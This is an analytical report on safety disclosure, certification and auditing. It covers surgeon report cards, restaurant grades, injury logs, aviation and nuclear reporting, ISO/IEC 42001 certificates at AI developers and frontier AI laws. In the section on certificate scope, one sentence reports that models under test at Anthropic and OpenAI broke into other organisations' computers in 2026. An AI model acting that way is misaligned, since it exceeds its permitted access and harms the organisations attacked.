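Baker and colleagues cite a study by Delmas and others (2010) in which investor-owned American power companies moved to cleaner fuels after they had to disclose their fuel mix. The shift was larger among companies that sold mainly to households. They also cite research in which large Indian paper mills cut pollution under a public rating scheme, with a stronger effect in richer areas. A whole company's fuel mix or a single rating for a mill is easier to understand than a list of chemical concentrations.

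Bonetti and colleagues compare public pressure to a tax on pollution. If complaints, lost investment and labour disputes cost a company $2 million and better wastewater handling costs $1 million, the company saves money by cleaning up. If they cost it only $200,000, it can publish the figures and keep polluting. This fits Johnson's results for areas with weak unions, where employers had the same information about their neighbours and did nothing.

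Making information easier to find can increase pressure on companies without changing what they have to reveal. The mine rule did this by linking violations to the name of a listed company. In the fracking study, water quality improved further as a central website, FracFocus, made the disclosures more accessible. Both the rule and the website let outsiders compare companies without assembling the records themselves.

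The figures varied more in quality than in accessibility. Government inspectors found the violations reported for mines and those announced in OSHA's press releases, so companies couldn't leave them out. Water suppliers and the factories in the Toxics Release Inventory had more control over their numbers. Fracking companies did too, but Bonetti and colleagues used water samples to judge the results, so misreporting chemicals could not have produced the improvement.

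In most of these cases, regulation as well as disclosure gave managers a reason to improve safety. Inspectors visited surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and could impose fines or close a mine. Water suppliers and ordinary workplaces also had to meet legal standards. A manager who fixed a fault to avoid bad publicity was therefore doing what the law already required, so the studies can't show how much publicity would have achieved without that requirement. The fracking disclosure rules provide a closer test of publicity alone because federal regulation was minimal, and the improvement there was smaller than the headline results for water suppliers and OSHA's press releases.

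## When does publication lead firms to hide or distort results?

A published figure can improve without the firm becoming safer. In most of the successful schemes above, government inspectors found the violations or researchers had independent measurements, so firms had little room to cheat. Surgeons, restaurants and employers have had more influence over their own results.

### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

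In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery. In 1992 it began publishing individual surgeons' rates too, and in November of that year Pennsylvania introduced similar "report cards".

Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying in surgery and 20 with a 10% risk. If the surgeon operates on all 100, the expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away the 20 high-risk patients, the expected rate falls to 1%, although the surgeon is no more skilled and 20 people go without an operation they may badly need.

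The published rates took patients' recorded illnesses into account, but Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) explain in *Is More Information Better* why surgeons might still avoid sick patients. A database may list diabetes, but the doctor can see how severe it is. Many surgeons also do too few operations for luck to even out, and a few unlucky deaths can hurt a reputation more than equally good luck would help it. If skill matters most in difficult cases, weak surgeons have another reason to avoid sick patients, because their results look almost as good as anyone's when they operate only on healthier people.

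In a 1996 survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

To test this, the researchers compared elderly bypass patients with all elderly patients admitted to hospital for a heart attack. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose whom they admit. They used hospital spending on each patient in the previous year to judge how ill the patient had been.

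| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |

Spending on heart attack patients rose by similar amounts everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, bypass surgery went to healthier patients than before. A difference-in-differences analysis found that the extra bypass operations after a heart attack all went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients received less angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, and waited longer for treatment. The share of sicker patients readmitted for heart failure rose by about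 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. One version of the analysis also found more deaths among them, but another did not.

Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with a large fall in deaths. Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall, of about one percentage point, when they looked only at people who had the operation. They attribute this fall to healthier patients being chosen for surgery.

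Only two states published report cards, so some other change in those states could have distorted the estimates, although the harm to sicker patients remained when the comparison included only three neighbouring states. The data also cover at most the first four years, so they would not show any improvement that took longer. One sign of a benefit was that more of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them.

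Later research gives a more mixed picture. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) found that doctors in three states that published angioplasty results performed the procedure on 38% of elderly heart attack patients, compared with 43% in other states, but overall death rates did not differ significantly. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) found that Pennsylvania's surgeons improved after the report cards, and that learning how they compared with their peers had about four times as much effect as the prospect of gaining or losing patients. If so, a hospital might get much of the benefit by showing surgeons the comparison privately.

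Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital that refused to operate on a heart attack patient would still have to count that patient's death. New York chose a simpler remedy for angioplasty. From 2006, its published results excluded patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts suddenly cannot pump enough blood. Bangalore and colleagues (2016) found that these patients then received angioplasty more often and fewer of them died in hospital. However, the published figures no longer cover some of the patients who most need good care.

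### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Some cities made display compulsory immediately, and others did so later.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and that restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Scores could have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so the paper also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 20% relative to the rest of California.

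The finding was central to the theory in *Full Disclosure*, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*) found, while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle, that hospital admissions for food-borne illness varied so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had seemed different, they extended the original five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law.

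The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study began. Contamination at a single large egg ranch appears to have been the main cause. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and salmonella declined across the region. Neighbouring Orange County has not graded restaurants in modern times, but its cases fell at least as fast:

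| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

The outbreak had not reached Northern California, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades in 1998, and found a similar apparent effect.

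The original statistical model had another fault. It used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, and the effect of grades should have been

(change in food-borne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other disorders in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

But the model assumed that the two kinds of illness had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. In fact food-borne illness fell there while other disorders rose. The error matters most when the rest of Southern California serves as the comparison. Measured in logarithms, where small changes are close to percentages, food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of the region. Other disorders rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The correct calculation is therefore

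(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

which is practically no effect. The original model replaces both regional trends with a single average of −0.05 and, with the same data, gives an apparent fall of about a quarter.

In a 2019 reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to California as a whole. They acknowledged that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too.

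*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) gives good reasons to doubt this. The decline began in 1994, four years before the grades. Inspectors needed months to visit the county's more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually and reached Los Angeles first. Instead, the apparent effect was just as large across the whole region and was present in the first three months. Handan-Nader and Ho also report that Jin and Leslie accept that the corrected model is more trustworthy.

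The Los Angeles data therefore provide no reliable evidence that grades prevented illness. Grades may still have had a small benefit, which would be hard to detect because the county had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and restaurant revenue.

### Scores just above the line

Restaurants in Los Angeles start each inspection with 100 points and lose some for each violation. A score of 90 earns an A, so going from 89 to 90 is worth far more to the owner than going from 90 to 91. Makofske (2020), in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption*, argues that publishing letter grades therefore creates a much stronger incentive to manipulate scores than publishing the scores would. Inspectors do the scoring, but an owner can plead for a higher score or offer something in return.

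Makofske, in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment*, reports that a suspicious number of restaurant scores had long been exactly 90. Los Angeles County responded by deducting three extra points from restaurants with two or more major violations (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System*, 2016). Two such violations, at four points each, used to leave a restaurant with 92 and an A, but now leave it with 89 and a B. An inspector who wants to be lenient can still record one of the two as minor, and inspectors in Los Angeles seem to have understated some violations when the full penalty would have been much higher.

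Grades can also be uninformative even when no one cheats. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego gets an A. In New York, inspectors score so differently that a good result does little to predict how clean the kitchen will be later. Disputes over grades there have also taken inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

Thresholds also affect how hard firms try. Bovay's *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* studied chicken producers that the authorities sorted into categories by how often salmonella was found on carcasses. Producers worked to reach a better category but made less effort when they missed the threshold. Publishing the categories reduced this effect, but some producers still gave up when the threshold was too strict.

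Publishing a firm's score, rather than only whether it passed a cutoff, would remove most of the reward for crossing the cutoff. A regulator can also keep the cutoff secret, as OSHA did with the fine level that triggered its press releases.

### Injuries that employers leave out

An employer keeps its own injury log, so it can make its safety record look better without persuading an inspector. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the logs of 38 contractors at a large American construction site with medical claims to the site's shared insurance scheme. The logs showed 3.1 injuries per 100 workers a year, but the claims revealed another 10.9 that should have been logged.

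In a study of one building site, contractors left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs if their workers thought management took safety seriously, and 81% if their workers thought it did not. If two such firms each had 100 injuries, the first would record 53 and the second 19, so a customer comparing their logs would prefer the second. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, but this pattern is worrying because it makes the worse employers look safer.

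Some workplace injuries are never recorded in employers' injury logs. A 2009 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) described workers who did not report injuries because they feared being fired or losing a bonus tied to a low injury rate. Employers worried about insurance costs and losing contracts. More than a third of the health practitioners the GAO surveyed had been pressured to undertreat a worker so that the injury would not have to be recorded. For example, a cut has to be recorded if it is closed with stitches but not if it is only bandaged.

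The GAO also found that OSHA's inspectors did not always interview workers when auditing injury logs, even though workers were the only source of information the employer did not supply. It recommended requiring interviews. Matching the logs to insurance claims or hospital records is another check, though a firm can defeat it by discouraging workers from seeing a doctor.

Regulators and researchers can also rely on counts of injuries that are hard to hide. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, found that unionised American mines had fewer deaths and 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as amputations and fractures, than comparable non-union mines. But they reported more injuries overall. The most likely explanation is that union members feel freer to report minor injuries. If so, ranking mines by total injuries would put some of the safer ones near the bottom.

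The evidence that these checks expose under-recording is stronger than the evidence that they reduce it. Re-checks in Gujarat seem to have done both, but they covered smoke, which an engineer can measure again. Injuries are harder to re-check because some, such as a strained back, may leave no trace outside the company.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

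The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts may call the person who sent a report for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person and add the report to a public database. They also report urgent hazards to the FAA or others who can fix them.

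The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not reveal a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke the rules.

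The system has collected well over a million reports, and some have led to specific improvements, such as clearer charts and changes to confusing procedures. Showing that it made flying safer overall is much harder. Fatal accidents on American airlines have become far rarer since 1976, but the rate had already been falling for decades. The system began nationwide, so there was no comparison group. Other changes could have reduced accidents too. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and better engines, simulators and collision alarms followed.

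Researchers also can't measure danger by counting the reports. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is. A rise in reports of planes flying too close to each other could mean that it is happening more often, or that more pilots have heard about the protection from fines.

### Private ratings of nuclear plants

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies. The team spends about two weeks there, watches operators at work, and gives the plant a rating from 1 (the best) to 5, which INPO does not make public.

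Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the nuclear industry uses the plant ratings of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO tells the companies' chief executives how the plants have done at a closed annual meeting, so the chief executive responsible for a badly run plant has to face others whose own plants could close if it has an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

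This pressure took years to work at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had repeatedly criticised the management. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top executives soon left. The letter seems unlikely to have had the same effect without the shutdown.

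Plants did become more reliable. Unplanned emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from several a year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the 2000s. But every company that operated a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and about half of the reactors later changed owners. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that some measures of safety improved after these sales, perhaps because the new owners lost more money whenever a reactor stopped.

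The ratings also don't guarantee that a plant is free of dangerous faults. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had been spreading for years, and both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant during that time.

### Publicity or candour

A firm deciding whether to report a mishap faces much the same choice as an auditor tempted to give a false pass. If reporting costs the firm C in lost business and bad publicity, and p and L are again the chance and the cost of getting caught, a firm that cares only about money hides the mishap when

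C > p × L.

An explosion is almost impossible to hide, so publication does little to discourage firms from reporting one honestly. But only two people may know about a valve that sticks for ten seconds and then closes. If hiding the fault has a 2% chance of being discovered and discovery would cost the firm $20 million, the expected loss is $400,000, and the firm will hide the fault whenever reporting it would cost more than that. A confidential scheme lowers the firm's cost of reporting, and protection from fines lowers the cost for the employee who noticed the valve.

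This suggests publishing reports of deaths, large releases and other serious outcomes, but letting people report near misses in confidence. American aviation does roughly this. Federal investigators publish the causes of accidents and name the airline, while NASA publishes near-miss reports without names.

In the nuclear industry, the NRC publishes its inspectors' findings for each reactor, along with figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, but INPO's ratings stay private. A campaign group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public.

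When reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether anyone acts on them. INPO's members had unusually strong reasons to act, since an accident at one plant could close the rest. Where firms lack such a shared interest, a regulator can receive the full reports and publish only totals, as some AI laws provide for incidents at developers. The public then has to trust the regulator to press for fixes.

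## What do AI developers' certificates show?

AI developers that want an outsider to vouch for their safety management can seek certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like the standards for quality and workplace safety. Any company that makes or uses AI can apply, including a hospital that buys a chatbot to book appointments.

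Anthropic (2025) called its certificate "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing AI risks. The certificate's value depends on what the standard requires and which parts of the company the auditors examined.

### What the standard requires

The first three of ISO 42001's ten clauses give definitions and background. Auditors check the other seven, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*.

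| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out what affects its AI risks, and set the scope of the management system |
| 5. Leadership | Give senior managers responsibility for the system |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and plan how to deal with them |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and documents |
| 8. Operation | Put the plans into practice |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, audit itself and have managers review the system |
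| 10. Improvement | Correct faults and their causes |

Most of this could also appear in a standard for factories. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* includes one addition in its summary, an assessment of how an AI system could affect people, for instance through unsafe or unfair decisions.

The standard also has an annex of 38 controls, which are more specific measures. A control on data, for example, could involve recording where training data came from. *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide from the compliance vendor Konfirmity, sorts the controls into nine areas: AI policy, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the AI life cycle, data, transparency, use, and relationships with other companies.

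A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. Mohandas explains that it must write a *statement of applicability*, which gives its reasons for including or leaving out each one. A company that buys no data or models can reasonably leave out a control on suppliers. But the company bases these choices on its own risk assessment, so a developer that wrongly believes its models are useless to hackers has little reason to adopt strong controls against hacking. An auditor can challenge a weak justification, but can't cite a safeguard that every developer must have. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

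The company also sets the scope. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, a guide from the large certifier DNV, lists defining the scope among the client's tasks before the audit. Gierl (2026) points out in *ISO 42001* that the company must also state its role for each system in scope, for example whether it develops the system or only uses it.

Scope matters because one company's certificate doesn't automatically cover another company's use of the same system. In its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, Microsoft tells customers they can use its certificate for the Copilot assistant in their own assessments, but must hire an assessor to examine how they have set up Copilot. In its *ISO 42001 FAQs*, AWS refers readers to the certificate itself for the services it covers.

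### Who holds a certificate, and for what

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, according to Patil, in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Several large AI companies now advertise one:

| Company | What it says the certificate covers | First certificate | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Announced November 2024 | Schellman |
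| Anthropic | Its "AI management system", with no list of products | Announced January 2025 | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, with separate certification for other products | March 2025 | Not named |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Date not given | Not named |

Schellman is the firm led by Avani Desai, the critic of the White House accord. The American national accreditation body, ANAB, accredits it.

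In July 2025 Microsoft announced that it had extended certification to Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that supplies models to other businesses. CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*, an article in the Polish trade press, reports eight certified products, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its accreditations and describes a management system covering its consumer and business products and models. CEPA counts OpenAI as certified. But the overview in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO standards, on information security and privacy, and omits ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products meet which standards, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001 either. OpenAI may not have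 updated these pages, but a customer who needs the certificate should ask to see it.

Most of these descriptions concern products, and it is unclear from them whether the certificates cover research, training and internal testing. Google's list does not mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models. AWS's Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, so its certificate doesn't necessarily cover how those developers trained them. OpenAI's description includes models and calls the company an AI "producer", which suggests that the certificate covers some development work. Anthropic's announcement mentions design, development and testing, but doesn't identify which models or teams the auditors looked at.

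An auditor who examines only finished products may never see how the company runs its tests. That gap could be important, since models under test at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The certificates should state their scope. Anthropic offers its certificate through its Trust Center, and Google's is in IAF CertSearch, an online database of certificates.

Companies have announced only clean audit results. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that auditors of Microsoft 365 Copilot found no nonconformities and suggested no improvements, for the second audit in a row.

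These companies may have excellent management systems, but an easy audit would produce the same result. Companies are also less likely to advertise bad results. And clients can pay for help before the official audit. DNV, for instance, offers a "gap analysis" in which the certifier identifies weaknesses for the client to correct. This may make the company safer, but it also means that a clean audit report is weak evidence of how many faults the company started with. As with the Alberta firms whose scores clustered near 100%, customers can't use such results to tell a careful company from a very careful one.

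### Rules for the certifiers

An auditor who can check a factory's paperwork may not know whether an AI developer's tests make sense. ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to address this problem. ISO (2025) describes it as an addition to its general rulebook for certifiers. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says that certifiers of AI management need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

ISO/IEC (2025) included sections on auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest and the scope of certificates, and a binding annex on audit time. The annex could be useful because a required audit time makes it harder for certifiers to compete by doing less work, as many auditors in Gujarat probably did, though it can't ensure that they spend the time well.

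ISO/IEC 42006, which sets specialised rules for auditing AI management systems, came out in July 2025, after AWS, Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot had received their first certificates. The auditors may still have been competent, and Schellman already had ANAB accreditation when it certified Anthropic. Later audits should give better evidence of what the new rules achieve. But developers still choose their certifiers, so certifiers remain under pressure to please them.

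### A model that can carry out cyberattacks

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it can break into a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would first need to know whether the model is in scope. If the certificate covers only products already on sale, the auditor may have no reason to ask about a model that the developer is still testing. If the model is in scope, the auditor would look at how the developer handled the result. A safety framework deals more directly with what the model can do:

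| Issue | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the danger | Did the company have a process for assessing risks, and did staff follow it? | Does the model show signs of a listed danger, such as skill at cyberattacks? |
| Judging the danger | Did the company apply the criteria it had set? | Has the model reached the threshold for that danger? |
| Safeguards | Did the company choose controls, justify its choices and put them into practice? | Which safeguards must be in place at this threshold? |
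| Release | Did the right people take and record the decision? | May the company release the model, or must it add safeguards or stop? |

The standard sets no limit on how often a model may succeed at hacking. A developer could pass the audit after deciding that 3 successes in 10 attempts is acceptable, recording its reasons and assigning someone to monitor the risk. Another developer could cancel its model after the same result and also pass.

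*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo led by researchers in Oxford, examined this difference in more detail. It compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, which gives guidance on managing risk of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies that guidance to AI. It mostly set aside ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard covers a whole management system, of which risk management is only one part. Its results therefore apply to a certified company's risk assessment rather than to certification as a whole.

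The frameworks were more specific than the standards about what developers should look for and do. They named dangers in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Microsoft first looked for early signs of a dangerous ability and tested more deeply if it found them. Meta linked its thresholds to decisions about whether to stop development, withhold a model, or release it. Some frameworks also provided for outside testing of models, which the standards rarely mention.

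But the frameworks often didn't explain what a test result implies about risk. In most risk management standards, the level of risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and a success rate of 3 in 10 on a test measures neither.

The model's test result isn't enough to estimate the expected damage from attacks, which also depends on how many criminals the developer's safeguards stop. Suppose 200 criminals a year would try to use the model to attack one business each, 30% of attacks succeed, as in the test, and each successful attack costs the victim $5 million. If the safeguards stop 95% of the criminals, 10 get through, 3 attacks succeed and the expected damage is $15 million a year. If the safeguards stop only 80%, 40 get through, 12 attacks succeed and the expected damage is $60 million a year.

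All these numbers are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate them, but the exercise still forces the developer to say how well its safeguards must work. Microsoft's framework partly did this by comparing the risk before and after safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues found that such comparisons were less common in other frameworks. They also found that frameworks rarely made clear how far uncertainty had influenced the thresholds.

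Other industries have had time to agree on numerical safety limits. In aviation, the accepted limit for failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely is less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of non-stop flight by a single plane. Engineers can estimate such rare events partly because they know how often individual parts fail, but nobody has comparable failure rates for the safeguards on a new AI model.

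Ziosi and colleagues also note that standards stress the need for enough resources to manage risks, while most frameworks are vague about this or don't mention it. For example, a developer might promise thorough testing before each release in its framework but give three people only four days to do it. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who asked about staffing and workload could find that problem without knowing anything about hacking.

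A developer could combine the two approaches by making its safety framework part of the certified management system. Auditors would then check whether the company ran the promised tests and applied its own thresholds. Anthropic says that its certificate "builds on" work that includes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but does not say that auditors checked compliance with it. Even if they did, they would be checking against a policy that Anthropic writes itself. Responsible Care had the same weakness, because chemical companies chose the pollution targets that auditors could check.

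### A European standard for individual systems

A newer European standard, EN 18286, is stricter in some of these respects. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a way to comply with Article 17 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement, to run a quality management system.

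According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, EN 18286 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a reason to adopt it, although the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

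*EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026) compares the standard of that name with ISO/IEC 42001. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit concerns how an organisation governs its AI. EN 18286 also requires the provider to have evidence for each AI system, from its first design until its retirement. The provider must check each system's design, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies choose which of its data controls to adopt and has no equivalent to the EU AI Act's rules on reporting serious incidents. Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, which sells certification and so benefits if companies think they need both standards, but these differences follow from what Article 17 of the Act requires.

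EN 18286 would do little about the model in the hacking example, because under the Act, being good at cyberattacks doesn't by itself make a model a high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model would need a quality management system for the tool, but the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

Providers of other systems can still use EN 18286 as a guide. Naderi and colleagues judge that an auditor could fully assess about 47% of its requirements at such a company and another 37% after reinterpreting them, while the remaining 16% lose their meaning. The main difficulty is that EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. If the high-risk requirements don't apply, a certificate of "quality" means almost nothing unless the company declares which other requirements it meets.

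### Do the workplace results carry over?

Certified American workplaces had 20% fewer injuries than similar uncertified ones, while Danish workplaces showed no improvement after certification. Even if the American result is right, AI developers differ from those workplaces in several ways that probably make certification less effective against catastrophic risks.

Most of the common hazards in factories are well known. Saws have injured people for centuries, and a blade guard is a proven remedy. Under Guide 51, ISO and IEC's guide to safety standards, designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings to the user. Ziosi and colleagues list several safeguards for AI, such as further training, filters against misuse and gradual release, but nobody has decades of accident records showing which of them work. Researchers have also done little to find out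 whether established methods of tracing how a system could fail, such as fault tree analysis, work for frontier AI. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer assessed its risks, but will find it much harder to judge whether the developer assessed the right ones.

Technology also changes faster at AI companies than in factories, where a metal press usually works in much the same way from one audit to the next. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot relied mainly on one family of models when Microsoft first had it certified in 2025, and on several a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index typically lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, about seven models take the lead between yearly audits. No single developer releases all seven, but each has to decide what to do about new abilities much more often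 than an auditor visits.

An auditor can easily see that a machine is missing a guard, but a dangerous ability in an AI model may appear only when someone asks the right question or gives the model the right tools. The auditor can read the developer's test results, but checking them requires running the model. BSI's certification business also tests AI models, and Naderi and colleagues present that testing as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, not as part of it.

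A yearly visit can also miss short-lived failures. Suppose a developer releases 12 new models or major updates in a year and skips the safety review for one. If the auditor reads the records of four releases chosen at random, the chance of finding the failure is one in three. Even if the auditor finds it, that release may have been in use for months. In a factory, by contrast, a machine guard removed in March may well still be missing when the auditor arrives in September, and replacing it protects every worker who uses the machine from then on.

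Who bears the costs of an accident may matter just as much. Preventing accidents saves a factory money, but if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage. Misuse is therefore more like pollution than workplace accidents, and outside audits of Responsible Care members had no measurable effect on pollution. A developer still has a reputation to protect, but there is less reason to expect certification to work where the firm saves less money by improving.

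Management routines can outlast any one model, which is a good reply to the points about speed. A company might require someone outside the product team to approve every release, give a named person the power to stop a test at night, and keep a log of tests that went wrong. Those rules apply to next year's models as well as this year's. CentrumXP reports that Microsoft expanded the structures that oversee Copilot's models as it added more of them. And an auditor doesn't have to understand every model to check whether the company followed its release rule each time.

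Lo and colleagues' results offer some support for this reply, since certified safety systems brought larger gains in complex, tightly coupled operations. AI developers might benefit for the same reason. When many teams are changing a system at once, it helps to know who has to approve a change and what happens if a test fails.

But a routine's value depends on how well people carry it out. Suppose a company requires every model to pass a cyber test before release, and the test is a year old. A new model might pass despite having an ability the test doesn't look for. The company would have followed its rule, and the auditor would have a complete set of signatures. Someone with technical knowledge still has to keep updating the test.

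Certification therefore seems more likely to prevent ordinary management failures at AI developers than to reveal an unfamiliar danger. It could help prevent a skipped review, an incident that nobody followed up, or a test environment that nobody was responsible for securing. Preventing such failures would be valuable because some of them could contribute to a catastrophe. But the 20% reduction in workplace injuries can't be used to estimate how much safer certification makes a frontier developer.

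It would be difficult to measure the effect of ISO/IEC 42001 directly. The first large cloud provider to announce a certificate did so only in November 2024, and there are too few frontier developers for a comparison like those in the workplace studies. Researchers might eventually find enough certified companies among the many ordinary businesses that sell or use AI. As with workplace injuries, they would need some records of failures from sources other than the companies. Such a study could show whether certified businesses have fewer problems with products such as customer service chatbots, but those problems may have very different causes from a major cyberattack.

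## What must frontier AI developers publish, report or have audited?

ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary, but since 2025 lawmakers have imposed some safety duties on frontier developers. A developer may have to publish a process, such as how it tests its models for dangerous abilities; report an outcome, such as a death that a model helped to cause; or let an outsider check its work.

So far the laws contain many duties to publish processes, a few to report outcomes, and very little outside checking:

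| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
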